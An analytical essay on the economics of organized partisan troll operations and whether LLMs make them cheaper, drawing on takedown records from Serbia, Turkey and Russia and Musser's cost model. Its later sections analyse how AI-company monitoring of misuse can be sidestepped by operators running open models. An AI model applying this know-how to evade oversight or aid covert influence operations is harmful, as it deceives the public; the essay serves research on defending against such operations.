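# Does Generative AI Change the Economics of Organized Partisan Troll Operations?

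## What troll operations do and what they pay for

A partisan troll operation is a type of influence operation, an organized attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. A party, a candidate, a ruling government, or a firm working for one of them runs it, mainly through fake or paid social media accounts. For years, these operations relied on office workers who wrote posts under invented names. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone has been able to get passable posts from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text. How much that changes the economics depends on what else the operators pay for.

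### From client to reader

In an invented country, a new bridge closes for repairs six months after it opened. The governing party's campaign manager, who is the client, asks a public relations firm to shift the blame. A strategist at the firm decides to claim that the opposition mayor held up the maintenance money, and sends this line to the staff that morning. One account operator runs twelve accounts, including ones posing as a nurse, a retired bus driver and a football fan. She rewrites the line in a different voice for each account and posts the versions under news stories about the bridge. Her colleagues' accounts like and repeat the posts. That evening a commuter reading the comments sees four apparently unconnected people blaming the mayor and concludes that this is what the town thinks.

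Even if the mayor really did hold up the money, the four comments are deceptive because one person wrote them all for a wage. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines influence operations as covert or deceptive efforts to influence a target audience, whether or not their claims are true. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, similarly says in its *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) that it removes networks for their behaviour, mainly their use of fake accounts, whatever they post and whether they are foreign or domestic. Operators do not always want to persuade. Some try to rouse people who already agree, and others only want to crowd out an awkward story, in which case the quality of any single post hardly matters.

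*Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (JURIST, 2023) reports that Meta removed a Serbian network in which employees of the ruling Serbian Progressive Party, known as its Internet Team, worked to "create a perception of widespread and authentic grassroots support". In 2020 Facebook suspended fake personas linked to Brazilian lawmakers and to the staff of President Jair Bolsonaro. The work includes more than writing. A network supporting Tanzania's government filed false copyright complaints to get activists' accounts suspended.

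A party that posts under its own name is campaigning openly, even when the post is nasty. So is a volunteer who shares the party's slogan from her own account, even if a staffer wrote it, as long as nobody pays her and she hides nothing. The difference is hard to see from outside, because fifty sincere supporters pasting one slogan look a lot like copypasta, the identical text that many accounts paste in a troll operation. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute use the term "cyber troops" for government or party actors whose task is to manipulate opinion online.

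Foreign state operations use many of the same methods, sometimes on the same pages. In June 2026 DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research group, described a domestic network attacking Filipino activists' Facebook pages while a Chinese network exploited those pages to attack the government. Foreign operations are often better documented, which makes them useful but imperfect benchmarks. An LLM probably helps foreign operators more, because they have to pay for fluency and local knowledge that a party's own staff already have.

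### Five things to pay for

The firm in the example has to cover five kinds of cost, and writing is only one of them.

Strategy and management work starts before any post and includes choosing the political line, briefing staff and reporting to the client. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a rare example of the services a vendor offers. A ChatGPT user connected to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, asked for a translation of a list of services for unnamed clients, which included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual website, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Related proposals for Africa added local agents and large events, and the most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. These were sales pitches, and OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched them.

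An LLM takes over writing and image-making more directly than any other part of the work. In the bridge example, this means the operator's twelve versions of one sentence and any pictures that go with them.

Troll operations also need accounts, preferably ones with a history. In a Carnegie Endowment (2022) collection on investigating influence operations, Jacob Wallis recalls studying 940 accounts that Twitter attributed to the Chinese state. Some had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment before they switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. His team hypothesized that a middleman had bought them on the influence-for-hire market.

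Distribution means getting posts in front of real people, through followers, advertising, paid influencers or other accounts that amplify. In the Rybar case, the user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet drew over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed drew 57 on an account with 827. Because the text came from one batch, this is close to a controlled comparison, and the audience each account already had is the likeliest explanation for the gap. It is only six tweets, but a much larger set from before ChatGPT also shows operators with plenty of text and little engagement. Six networks that Twitter traced to China and Iran, all aimed at the 2022 US midterms, produced 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of those got no likes, according to DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign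 Influence Research Is Good Again*.

The last item is avoiding removal. Platforms suspend the accounts they catch, so operators must disguise their accounts or replace them. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by Alethea, a firm that tracks such networks, describes a Russian campaign in October 2026 that used separate accounts for these jobs. More than 50 personas each posted once, and over 1,000 bulk-created accounts pushed the posts into busy conversations. Alethea estimates that they produced 150,000 quote-posts in three days. By October 10 about 38,000 were still visible, because X had suspended the accounts that posted the rest.

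The distribution cost is the money an operation spends on getting accounts, avoiding removal, and putting posts in front of real people.

Some of this spending is fixed. The strategist's pay is the same whether the operator posts twelve comments or twelve hundred. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more post. For a human writer, that is a few minutes' wages. With an LLM, it is a tiny computing charge plus the wages of whoever checks the draft, and it depends heavily on the usable rate (p), the share of drafts that an operator can post with little or no editing. Accounts look like a fixed cost until platforms start suspending them. After that, each extra batch of posts uses up more accounts, so the distribution cost rises with output.

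Cheaper writing can save a troll operation at most what the operation spends on writing. If writing takes a fifth of the budget, making it free would cut the budget by a fifth.

### The forecast of January 2023

Goldstein and colleagues made a careful early attempt to predict how LLMs would change troll operations. Their report grew out of an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts, organized by OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They grouped the possible changes into actors, behaviour and content, a scheme borrowed from the disinformation researcher Camille François.

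On actors, they expected cheaper propaganda to attract a larger and more varied set of people, and they thought firms paid to run influence operations for political clients might gain an edge by automating their writing. On behaviour, they expected campaigns to become easier to scale and expensive tactics, such as testing a message on one platform before moving it to others, to become cheaper. They also expected new tactics, chiefly chatbots that argue with people one at a time. On content, they expected propagandists who don't know their target's language or culture to produce more convincing messages. They also expected operations to be harder to detect, because investigators had often caught them through repeated text and an LLM can word every post differently.

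The evidence for this was mostly experimental. A Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid program, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. Other researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics and equally often on others. Experiments like these show that machine-written text can pass as human, but not that it would save a troll operation money.

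In their forecast, Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that propagandists would find LLMs useful but much less sure how they would use them, and they described their scenarios as possible, not inevitable. They listed the means of spreading content as a separate requirement that a model does not supply. They also left open when a strong, free model with an easy interface would appear online. ChatGPT, released a few weeks before they published, was such a model.

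### Three claims to test

Several different changes sit inside that forecast, and they would leave different traces.

If AI mainly cuts costs, staff or budgets should shrink while output stays the same. Testing this requires payroll or contract figures from before and after AI adoption, ideally from the same operation. The figures must cover all spending, because a firm that lays off half its writers and spends the savings on replacement accounts has not reduced its total costs.

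If AI mainly raises volume, posts per operator or per account should rise. A larger total is weak evidence, because a client can always hire more people. Copypasta already allowed one person to fill a hashtag at almost no marginal cost, so better evidence would be an increase in *distinct* text per operator.

The claim that AI mainly changes who takes part is the hardest to establish. A newly identified operator may have run campaigns before without being caught, so there must be some reason to think they could not have done so, such as too little money, no staff or no command of the language.

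The claims can be compatible. A client on a fixed monthly retainer may well get more posts for the same money, which would look like a volume effect even though the cause is cheaper writing. The forecasts about content are harder to fit into this explanation. More persuasive text would affect results, which few sources measure well, while the effect of harder-to-detect text would appear, if anywhere, as lower spending on avoiding removal.

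### The Breakout Scale

Extra posts help a client only if people read them and, ideally, respond. Authentic engagement means replies, likes and shares from real people rather than from the operation's own accounts. Because an operation can fake likes, investigators need a measure that doesn't rely on them. Ben Nimmo, a long-time investigator of influence operations, proposed one in 2020 in *The Breakout Scale* and refined it in the Carnegie Endowment collection. It is based on how many platforms carry the content and how many communities see it, where a community is a like-minded group that gets its news from a common source.

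| Category | What puts an operation there | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that only retweet each other |
| 2 | Several platforms without leaving the community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on over 300 platforms and forums, mostly to silence |
| 3 | Several platforms, and several communities on each | The pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in four places picked it up |
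| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two Russian troll tweets |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| 6 | It causes, or credibly threatens, a real-world or policy effect | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had staged |

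Nimmo says that the scale measures potential impact from incomplete data, and that a long campaign is best rated at each moment. Secondary Infektion was in Category 2 for nearly all of its run and reached Category 5 once. Ratings can also be wrong. In October 2024 OpenAI put an operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional.

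Nimmo's scale is also hard to apply to partisan work. It puts a hyperpartisan Facebook page with thousands of devoted followers in Category 1 because the page wins no converts, but that page might satisfy a party that only wants its own voters angry enough to turn out. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) makes the related objection that the scale suits operations that seek virality and misses those that work through relationships. Its example is a commercial service that used fake personas to promote clients' political narratives, which Anthropic exposed in April 2025.

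### Only the exposed cases

What we know about troll operations comes only from those that were caught. Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020* counts 147 takedowns announced by Facebook and Twitter between 2018 and 2020, and Goldstein and colleagues warn that such figures are probably undercounts.

The public now gets less information about these operations. Meta published reports on the networks it removed almost monthly in 2021, but by 2026 it was publishing them half-yearly. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which put out more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, has closed. When X announced in August 2026 that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, it said that some 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy and told the public little about the others. DiResta, who worked on the Stanford analyses and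 co-wrote the 2023 forecast, has an obvious stake in complaining about this loss of information, but she is right that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact" in such announcements.

AI companies see only what people do with their own models. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked for help polishing a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports referred to Chinese models running on the operation's own machines. OpenAI would not have known any of this if the user had not come back for editing help. AI companies' records also cannot show how many operations don't use AI, because they cover only operations that do.

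Spending is even harder to observe. Budgets become public mostly through leaks and prosecutions, and occasionally by accident, as when the Rybar user pasted proposals into ChatGPT. Legal action can reveal details that platforms never publish. In July 2024, for example, the Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two domain names and searched 968 social media accounts belonging to an AI-assisted Russian bot farm. A ruling party's trolls face less risk of such exposure at home, where prosecutors may be reluctant to investigate them.

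These gaps distort the record in opposite directions. AI companies' reports make AI use look more widespread than it may be. Platform takedowns probably over-represent clumsy operators, and if LLMs eliminate copypasta, the operators who use them best are the most likely to go unnoticed. A drop in exposed operations after 2022 would therefore be very weak evidence of how many were running.

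## Staff, pay and output before 2022

The Oxford Internet Institute's inventory of cyber troops for 2020 gives the broadest picture of this industry before ChatGPT. Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard (2021), in *Industrialized Disinformation*, searched news reports for words such as "troll", "psyops" and "sock puppet" (a fake persona). They scored each outlet for credibility and excluded content farms and hyperpartisan blogs. Research assistants then read the academic and government literature and wrote a short study of each country, and outside experts checked the drafts. *Country Case Studies* (Bradshaw, Campbell-Smith and colleagues, 2021) lists more than 1,300 sources behind that work.

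The team found cyber troops in 81 countries, up from 70 a year earlier. Government agencies took part in 62 of them, and parties or politicians in 61, including in Tunisia's 2019 election and Michael Bloomberg's run in the US Democratic primary. Private firms worked for political clients in 48 countries, up from nine in 2017. The team counted every country with a credible report of such activity, so a country with one small network counts as much as Russia, and more journalism on the subject raises the total. Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt (2020), in *Trends in Online Influence Efforts*, used a narrower definition and counted campaigns instead of countries. In data running to 2019, they found 76 campaigns aimed abroad and only 20 in which governments targeted their own citizens. They included ruling parties only in autocracies, which leaves out much of the party work in democracies.

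Bradshaw and colleagues also sorted the countries they studied into three tiers of capacity. The 18 in the high tier, including Russia, India, the Philippines and Venezuela, have large staffs and budgets and work at home and abroad. The 36 in the medium tier, including Turkey, keep full-time staff all year. The 27 in the low tier have small teams that may stop work between elections. The tiers are a poor guide to output. Serbia is in the low tier, yet the network promoting its ruling party produced more tweets than any other that Twitter disclosed in April 2020. The detailed table from Bradshaw and colleagues lists Serbia's team as permanent and centralized, which does not fit their description of the low tier.

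Bradshaw and colleagues also give inconsistent dates for spending on private firms. They found almost $60 million in contracts between these firms and political clients, and their summary and main text date the spending from 2009. Their budget chapter instead says that governments signed more than $60 million of contracts between January 2019 and November 2020, which would raise the annual average from about $5 million to more than $30 million. The project's web page also gives 2009, and the budget chapter probably took its dates from the advertising figure in the same sentence, which does cover those 23 months. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) repeats the shorter period.

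Whichever dates are used, $60 million is a minimum. It covers only confirmed contracts, and Bradshaw and colleagues suspect that the true amount is much higher. It also leaves out every operation that a party or ministry runs with its own people. The advertising figure, about $10 million, comes from Facebook's announcements of the networks it removed, and a single Canadian firm working for political consultants in Ecuador spent about $1.38 million on Facebook ads. This advertising money pays for distribution, so cheaper writing does not reduce it.

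### Venezuela's plan

The inventory's most exact staffing example is a plan, leaked from Venezuela in 2018, to organize disinformation teams like an army. Each person was to manage 23 accounts, so a squad of ten would have 230, a company of 50 would have 1,150, a battalion of 100 would have 2,300 and a brigade of 500 would have 11,500. The last number is how many accounts a full brigade could operate, not how many anyone observed, and it doesn't show how often they would post.

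Recruits signed up for Twitter and Instagram accounts at government kiosks and received coupons for food and goods. In a country with severe food shortages, the coupons amounted to a wage, but they would not appear in any party's accounts. In Tajikistan, according to Bradshaw and colleagues, the education ministry assigned trolling to teachers and university professors, who were already on the government payroll.

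### The Internet Research Agency's payroll

The best-documented payroll is that of a foreign operation, the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg, Russia, whose employees ran fake accounts aimed at Russians and foreigners. Musser collected the press reports on it to estimate the cost of a human-written post. His hourly rates are in 2022 dollars, and he assumes 160 to 240 hours of work a month.

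*BuzzFeed News* reported in 2014 that the IRA had 600 employees and a budget of about $10 million for that year, half of it to be paid in cash. Musser assumes the cash was for wages, which gives an average of $3.62 to $5.44 an hour. That average includes managers, so the people writing posts probably earned less. Job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 offered 40,000 rubles a month, or $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. The range is wide mainly because the ruble collapsed in late 2014.

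In 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, a reporter for the St Petersburg publication *Fontanka* passed a job interview at Cyber Front Z, an operation that appears to have links to the IRA. Cyber Front Z offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour.

The quotas differ even more than the pay. IRA staff who ran Twitter accounts had to post 50 tweets in a shift of eight to ten hours, or 5 to 6.25 an hour. Cyber Front Z's quota was 200 comments a shift. Musser draws wages and quotas at random from across both ranges and gets an average cost of $0.44 per post, with extremes of $0.06 and $1.91.

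That average combines two quite different jobs. Matching each quota with the pay reported for the same kind of work gives a cost of roughly 72 to 87 cents for an IRA tweet in 2014 and roughly 7 to 11 cents for a Cyber Front Z comment in 2022. Part of the gap comes from the fall in pay, but most comes from the difference in quotas. The Twitter quota was probably lower because keeping up a persona takes time that a one-line comment under a news story does not. An LLM reduces the time spent writing, but the operator still has to log in, follow people and keep a character consistent, so it would not save the whole 80 cents.

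The budget also gives a rough limit on what the IRA could have saved by replacing staff with a model. If wages took half of it, even firing all 600 people would have saved only half, and nobody suggests that a model could replace the managers and technicians. The estimate that wages took half rests on one press report and on Musser's reading of "cash" as wages. If some salaries also went through the official books, wages took more than half.

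Employees also may not have met their quotas. If all 600 had met the Twitter quota on 20 days a month, they would have produced 600,000 tweets a month. Musser estimates from the sizes of the files Twitter released that all the Russian state-linked networks disclosed between October 2018 and December 2021 produced about 5 million tweets. Many IRA employees worked on other sites, and Twitter surely missed some accounts, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But multiplying staff by quota is not a safe way to estimate output.

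### Serbia's office hours

For party-linked operations the record is nearly the reverse, with precise figures for output and almost none for money. Twitter announced in April 2020 that it had removed 8,558 accounts promoting the Serbian Progressive Party (SNS) and its leader, President Aleksandar Vučić. The accounts had sent 43,067,074 tweets, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of April 2020 Twitter takedowns*. Most of the activity came in 2018 and 2019, around the "1 of 5 Million" protests against Vučić.

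Two months later the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) published *The Castle* (2020), which described how the party organized such work. A reporter had spent several months of 2019 watching an online system called Castle, which a group of programmers had entered through an account with a weak password. Its users were people, although Serbians call them bots. Each morning, during office hours, hundreds of them logged in, greeted the duty officer and waited for instructions. One day the organizers sent them 60 tweets to attack, mostly by opposition leaders. Castle awarded points for each person's comments, likes, retweets and shares. One of the programmers estimated that more than 1,500 people used the system each day.

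The reporter traced the system to an internet address registered at the party's Belgrade headquarters. The Stanford researchers, who had only Twitter's data, had said they could not establish a precise connection between the removed accounts and the SNS. BIRN's evidence links Castle quite firmly to the party, but BIRN did not match Castle's users to the 8,558 accounts, so the 1,500 people may be only partly the same as those who posted the 43 million tweets.

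Some of the users worked for state-owned companies, local councils and schools. An unnamed former member of the party's Internet team told a local news site that most of them had jobs in public companies and risked losing them if they disobeyed. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report Q42022* (2023) supports this, linking the Serbian network that Meta removed to the Internet Team and to state employees from around the country. That network had 5,374 Facebook accounts, 12 groups and 100 Instagram accounts, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. *Beyond detection* (Jovanovic-Harrington and Cornia, 2026), a later study of Serbian-language sources, concludes that the SNS depends on co-opted public employees, unlike the centralized bot farms common in autocracies, and that this helps it look authentic and avoid detection for longer.

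The cost of running Castle is unknown, and the party's financial reports do not explicitly mention the system. It required spending on servers, a domain, security certificates and administrators, but the largest cost was probably people's time, and taxpayers were already paying many of those people. It is also unclear whether the points were worth money. *Serbia's internet trolls*, a report by the German broadcaster DW, says that a troll's ranking determined their salary, while BIRN could not tell whether points brought any reward.

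Replacing writers with a model saves a private firm their wages, but it saves nothing for a party whose writers hold municipal jobs, because the party never paid them. Those jobs are also valuable to the party as patronage. Musser similarly speculates that bureaucracies that reward departments for their headcount may have a reason not to adopt LLMs. He also cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, largely through salaried officials.

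A spreadsheet leaked in 2023 named more than 14,500 alleged SNS bots. According to Global Voices' *Serbian ruling party troll farm leak revealed identities of over 14,500 ‘bots’* (2023), no independent source could verify the list, although reactions to it suggested that many of the people named were genuine. The list could include anyone who ever took part, so it is compatible with 1,500 people taking part on a given day.

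### Turkey's retweet rings

In June 2020 Twitter removed 7,340 accounts that it attributed to the youth wing of Turkey's ruling Justice and Development Party (AKP). *Political Retweet Rings and Compromised Accounts* (Grossman, Akis and colleagues, 2020) puts the accounts' output at about 37 million tweets, or roughly 5,000 per account, which is almost exactly the Serbian rate.

After the anti-government protests of 2013, the AKP recruited 6,000 people to counter its critics on social media. This is the only staffing figure, and there is no figure for pay. Grossman and colleagues see similarities between the recruits' tactics and those of the 2020 network but do not show that the same people ran it.

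The total of 37 million tweets overstates the output of the AKP's own people by an unknown amount. Twitter included accounts that the operators had hacked, some of which belonged to organizations critical of the government. Other accounts impersonated Elon Musk to promote cryptocurrency scams, or campaigned for soldiers' pensions and jobs for food engineers without any clear tie to the party.

Sources disagree on how many tweets the Serbian and Turkish networks posted. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) gives 37.8 million for the Serbian network in *Serbia*, while Stanford gives 43.1 million. For the Turkish network, ASPI's *Turkey* gives 21.9 million and Stanford gives 37 million. Musser's estimates are 17 million and 15 million, respectively. He calculated them from file sizes, using a ratio of about 340 megabytes per million tweets from one Russian file, which evidently did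 not hold for these networks. The Stanford researchers got their data directly from Twitter, so their totals are better, although the Turkish total needs a wide margin of error.

### Millions of posts, little writing

Bush (2020) found in *Fighting Like a Lion for Serbia* that over 85% of the Serbian tweets were retweets, which repost somebody else's tweet with one click. The accounts retweeted the party's official account more than 4.5 million times, a friendly newspaper 1.8 million times and President Vučić 1.7 million times. Many did nothing except retweet Vučić. The magazine Kosovo 2.0 describes one party worker, Slavko, who never argued with anyone and only liked, shared and retweeted.

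In Turkey, Grossman and colleagues found organized retweet rings, groups of accounts that exist to repost the same content. Nine accounts in a ring called AK Davam ("My AK Cause") sent 48,091 tweets, of which 506 were original. Seventeen accounts in a related ring sent 128,257 tweets, of which 98.6% were retweets. Most of this was apparently done manually, because only a small minority of the tweets in the whole network came from apps that can tweet automatically.

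Part of the rest was copied text. On 28 October 2014 somebody created 48 accounts with names in capital letters and no profile descriptions. They posted identical messages containing a poetic phrase about President Erdoğan, his photograph and a hashtag that was already trending. In an Egyptian network linked to the newspaper *El Fagr*, between three and six accounts would post the same text almost simultaneously, and an outer layer of accounts would then amplify it.

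Some operations relied more on automation. Twitter linked 3,104 accounts to a staffer of Honduras's president. About two thirds were created in the final year, and these appeared largely automated and mostly retweeted the president. Networks from Egypt and Saudi Arabia padded their accounts with automatic posts from religious apps. But Bradshaw and colleagues found accounts run by people in 79 of the 81 countries they studied and automated accounts in 57, so automation was usually an addition to human-run accounts.

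Without retweets, the Serbian baseline falls to 5.3 million tweets on ASPI's count, or about 6.5 million on Stanford's, and some of those were certainly copies. If 1,500 people sent everything during 2018 and 2019, each would have sent about 39 tweets a day, including weekends, but written at most six. If only 500 people were working, each would have written up to 18 a day. By these rough estimates, each person wrote far fewer than the 50 tweets a day that the IRA wanted from its Twitter staff.

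At Musser's average of 44 cents per post, which is based on Russian wages, writing all 43 million tweets by hand would have cost about $19 million. Writing only those that weren't retweets would have cost between $2.3 million and $2.8 million, and the party may not have paid its workers at all. Musser notes that LLMs would not bring comparable savings to operations that were already heavily automated, though they would greatly improve the quality of the text. The savings on retweets must also be small, since a model can't make a click much cheaper.

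Two ruling parties managed about 40 million posts with office workers and youth activists, so a network that sends that many with the help of an LLM has not necessarily done anything new. The benchmark for an AI-assisted operation to exceed is several thousand written posts per person over two years.

Even if these parties relied on retweets because writing was expensive, cheap text is unlikely to make them replace retweets with original posts on a large scale. The retweets raised the visible popularity of accounts that already had an audience, which a new tweet from an account with few followers cannot do. The median Serbian account had 66 followers and only ever received four reactions, and 3,244 accounts never received one. Bush notes that this is partly because so many accounts only retweeted, so the figures are not a clean measure of how the written posts performed. Turkey's AK Davam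 accounts did no better, with 99.2% of their tweets getting no engagement.

An AI effect is more likely in replies. The Serbian accounts swarmed tweets by opposition politicians with hostile comments, and each comment had to fit the tweet it answered. Some of these comments reached a larger public. Eurasia Review's *‘Vox Populi’* recounts how Serbian tabloids presented tweets from the network as the voice of ordinary people. Castle's organizers had trouble getting staff to vary their comments. One instruction told staff to use their own words and added, "DO NOT COPY THE GUIDELINE!!!" In Turkey, two accounts in one ring attacked the main opposition party six minutes apart with the same rhetorical question, with a different accusation in each.

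An LLM can do that kind of rewording cheaply. Before such tools were common, DW noted that automated bots could not yet write proper Serbian. According to the same article, the trolls' favourite all-purpose comment was "Congratulations, Vucic," which does not require a language model.

The table shows the baseline. A blank means there is no usable figure. No operation has a figure in every column, and the two largest networks have none for money.

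| Operation | Staff | Money | Accounts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, plan leaked in 2018 | 500 per brigade | Coupons for food and goods | Up to 11,500 per brigade | |
| Internet Research Agency, Russia, 2014 | 600 | About $10 million a year; average pay of $3.62–5.44 an hour | | Quota of about 50 tweets a shift for Twitter staff |
| Cyber Front Z, Russia, 2022 | | Pay of $1.41–2.78 an hour | | Quota of 200 comments a shift |
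| Network promoting Serbia's SNS, removed in 2020 | Hundreds a day; over 1,500 according to an outside programmer who tracked Castle | | 8,558 | 43.1 million tweets, over 85% of them retweets |
| Network linked to the youth wing of Turkey's AKP, removed in 2020 | 6,000 recruits in 2013, not firmly tied to this network | | 7,340 | About 37 million tweets |
| Network linked to the Honduran president's staff, removed in 2020 | | | 3,104 | 1.17 million tweets, 53% of them retweets |

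## How much cheaper AI makes the writing

Musser calculated his 44-cent average for a human-written post to compare it with the cost of getting the same post from an LLM. His comparison covers only the writing, for which an operator who can use three quarters of an LLM's drafts should expect to pay about a third of what human writers cost.

### The cost of one post

If a person writes every post, each one costs w/L, where w is her hourly wage in dollars and L is the number of posts she writes an hour. At $4 an hour and ten posts an hour, a post costs 40 cents. Musser's range of $0.06 to $1.91 comes from wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and quotas of 5 to 25 posts an hour.

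With an LLM, the same person prompts the model, reads each draft, and either posts it, perhaps after a light edit, or throws it away. Musser uses α for how many times faster she can do this than write from scratch, so she gets through αL drafts an hour. IC, the inference cost, is the price of running the model to produce one draft. Each draft then costs w/(αL) in wages plus IC. Only a share p of the drafts is usable, so the operator has to pay for 1/p drafts to get one post, and a post costs:

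(w/(αL) + IC) / p

Suppose that the $4-an-hour writer can review AI drafts five times as fast as she can write posts. She reads 50 drafts an hour, which costs 8 cents a draft in wages. If running the model adds 1 cent a draft and three quarters of the drafts are usable, a post costs 12 cents instead of 40, a saving of 70%. A campaign of 650,000 posts would cost $78,000 instead of $260,000, and about $69,000 of the $78,000 would still be wages.

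The LLM saves money when its cost per usable post, including human review, is lower than the cost of having a person write the post. This is true when p > 1/α + IC × L/w, where p is the share of drafts that are usable, α is how many times faster a person reviews a draft than writes a post, IC is the model's cost per draft, L is the number of posts a person writes per hour, and w is the hourly wage. The last term is small because a person's time costs so much more than the model's, and without it the condition is α > 1/p. A reviewer who throws away three of every four drafts therefore has to review more than four times as fast as she writes. Goldstein and colleagues had already published a simpler version of this rule, with the example that if 20% of drafts are usable, a person has to be able to read five posts in the time it takes to write one.

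Musser assumed that a person can review a post α times faster than write one, with α between 2 and 10, and found that using an LLM breaks even, on average, when about 25% of its drafts are usable. Averaged over his ranges, about 20 of those 25 points come from the reviewer's time and only about 4 from running the model. At a usable rate of 75%, the saving per post is over 67%, or about $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts. His 95% intervals are wide, at 12% to 51% for the break-even rate and $430,000 to $9.4 million for the savings.

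### How fast a reviewer works

Most of the uncertainty about the break-even rate comes from α, which nobody had measured for troll work, so Musser took his range from programming. Programmers using GitHub's AI assistant saved enough time to imply an α of at least 2.27. Engineers at Google accepted a quarter of the AI's suggestions and became 6% more efficient, which implies an α of 4.26. If GitHub's users also accepted only about a quarter of suggestions, their α was nearer 9 or 10. Reading a tweet is a different task from reading a line of code, and it's hard to say which is quicker relative to writing.

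If the running cost is close to zero, the fraction saved on writing is 1 − 1/(αp), regardless of the writer's wage.

| Usable rate (p) | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Costs twice as much | 20% saved | 60% saved |
| 50% | No saving | 60% saved | 80% saved |
| 75% | 33% saved | 73% saved | 87% saved |
| 100% | 50% saved | 80% saved | 90% saved |

In practice α and p trade off against each other, because a reviewer who spends longer repairing drafts can use a larger share of them but reviews fewer per hour.

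Musser also cites two workplace studies but found them of limited use because they did not report how many of the AI's suggestions workers rejected. This hardly matters for a rough estimate of savings, since the total time a worker saves already reflects both α and p. One study found that college-educated professionals spent 37% less time on their tasks with an LLM. The other found call centre workers 14% more efficient, which means about 12% less time for the same work. Both savings are well below 70%, though troll operators may well do better, because the studies tested early tools on tasks more demanding than a hostile reply to a politician.

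There is even less evidence about p. When researchers used GPT-3 to write propaganda articles, 16 of 18 made the intended argument, but the researchers' standard was low. At least six of the Rybar user's seven tweets (86%) appeared on X, but all seven came from a single prompt, and the user may not have been very selective.

The $3 million figure also depends on what the human posts would have cost. Comments at Cyber Front Z cost roughly 7 to 11 cents each. At that rate, writing 10 million by hand would cost $0.7 million to $1.1 million, so an operation with similar labor costs couldn't save $3 million. With α at 5 and p at 75%, it would save between $0.5 million and $0.8 million.

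### When the AI company is watching

OpenAI and similar companies can monitor what their customers ask for and close accounts that seem to belong to a troll operation. Musser models this with λ, the probability that any single draft leads to detection, and P, the cost of each detection to the operator. He sets P at half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, enough to open a new account and resume work. This adds Pλ to the cost of each draft and Pλ/p to the cost of each post.

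In the $4 example, a detection that wastes an hour and a quarter costs $5. If one draft in a thousand leads to detection, the cost of a post rises from 12 cents to less than 13. At one in a hundred, it rises to almost 19 cents. Writing everything by hand becomes as cheap only when slightly more than 4% of drafts lead to detection, and Musser's average break-even point for the same usable rate is also 4%. To reach that point, the company would have to catch the operator about 36,000 times during a campaign of 650,000 posts. In a summary for Georgetown's CSET, Musser wrote that detecting 10% of outputs could wipe out the savings but would be extremely hard.

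All of this assumes that the only alternative to the monitored model is a human writer. But anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machines, where no company sees the prompts. Suppose the monitored model produces usable drafts 75% of the time and the open one 70%. Posts from the open model cost 12.9 cents each in the example, so monitoring can't push the operator's cost per post above that. Monitoring can add at most $5,600 over the whole campaign, compared with $182,000 when human writing was the only fallback.

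Musser puts the cost for the same pair of usable rates at $740,000 over 10 million posts, which is probably a mistake. His formula gives about $96,000 with his average inputs and less than $1 million with even the most expensive inputs in his ranges, yet his interval runs up to $3 million. Elsewhere he puts the cost at under $250,000 when the open model performs 90% as well as the monitored one, which fits the formula. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion that open models sharply limit what monitoring can achieve.

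His assumption about P matters more. If a platform also responds to a detection by removing the fake accounts that carried the posts, the operator loses far more than two hours' work. But an operator who expects such losses has more reason to use an open model, so monitoring would still be a poor way to raise costs if P were higher.

In 2023 the best open models were clearly worse than the best monitored ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that since January the most capable open models had trailed closed ones by about four months on average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the leader on a widely used index in September, at 60% of the price. By 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

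These indexes measure much harder work than writing political comments, where open models caught up earlier. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) reports that, of the many models tested on election disinformation, Meta's open Llama 3 70B and Google's Gemini performed best. Many smaller open models performed comparably. If open and closed models have the same usable rate, monitoring adds nothing to an operator's costs, because the operator can switch to an open model for free.

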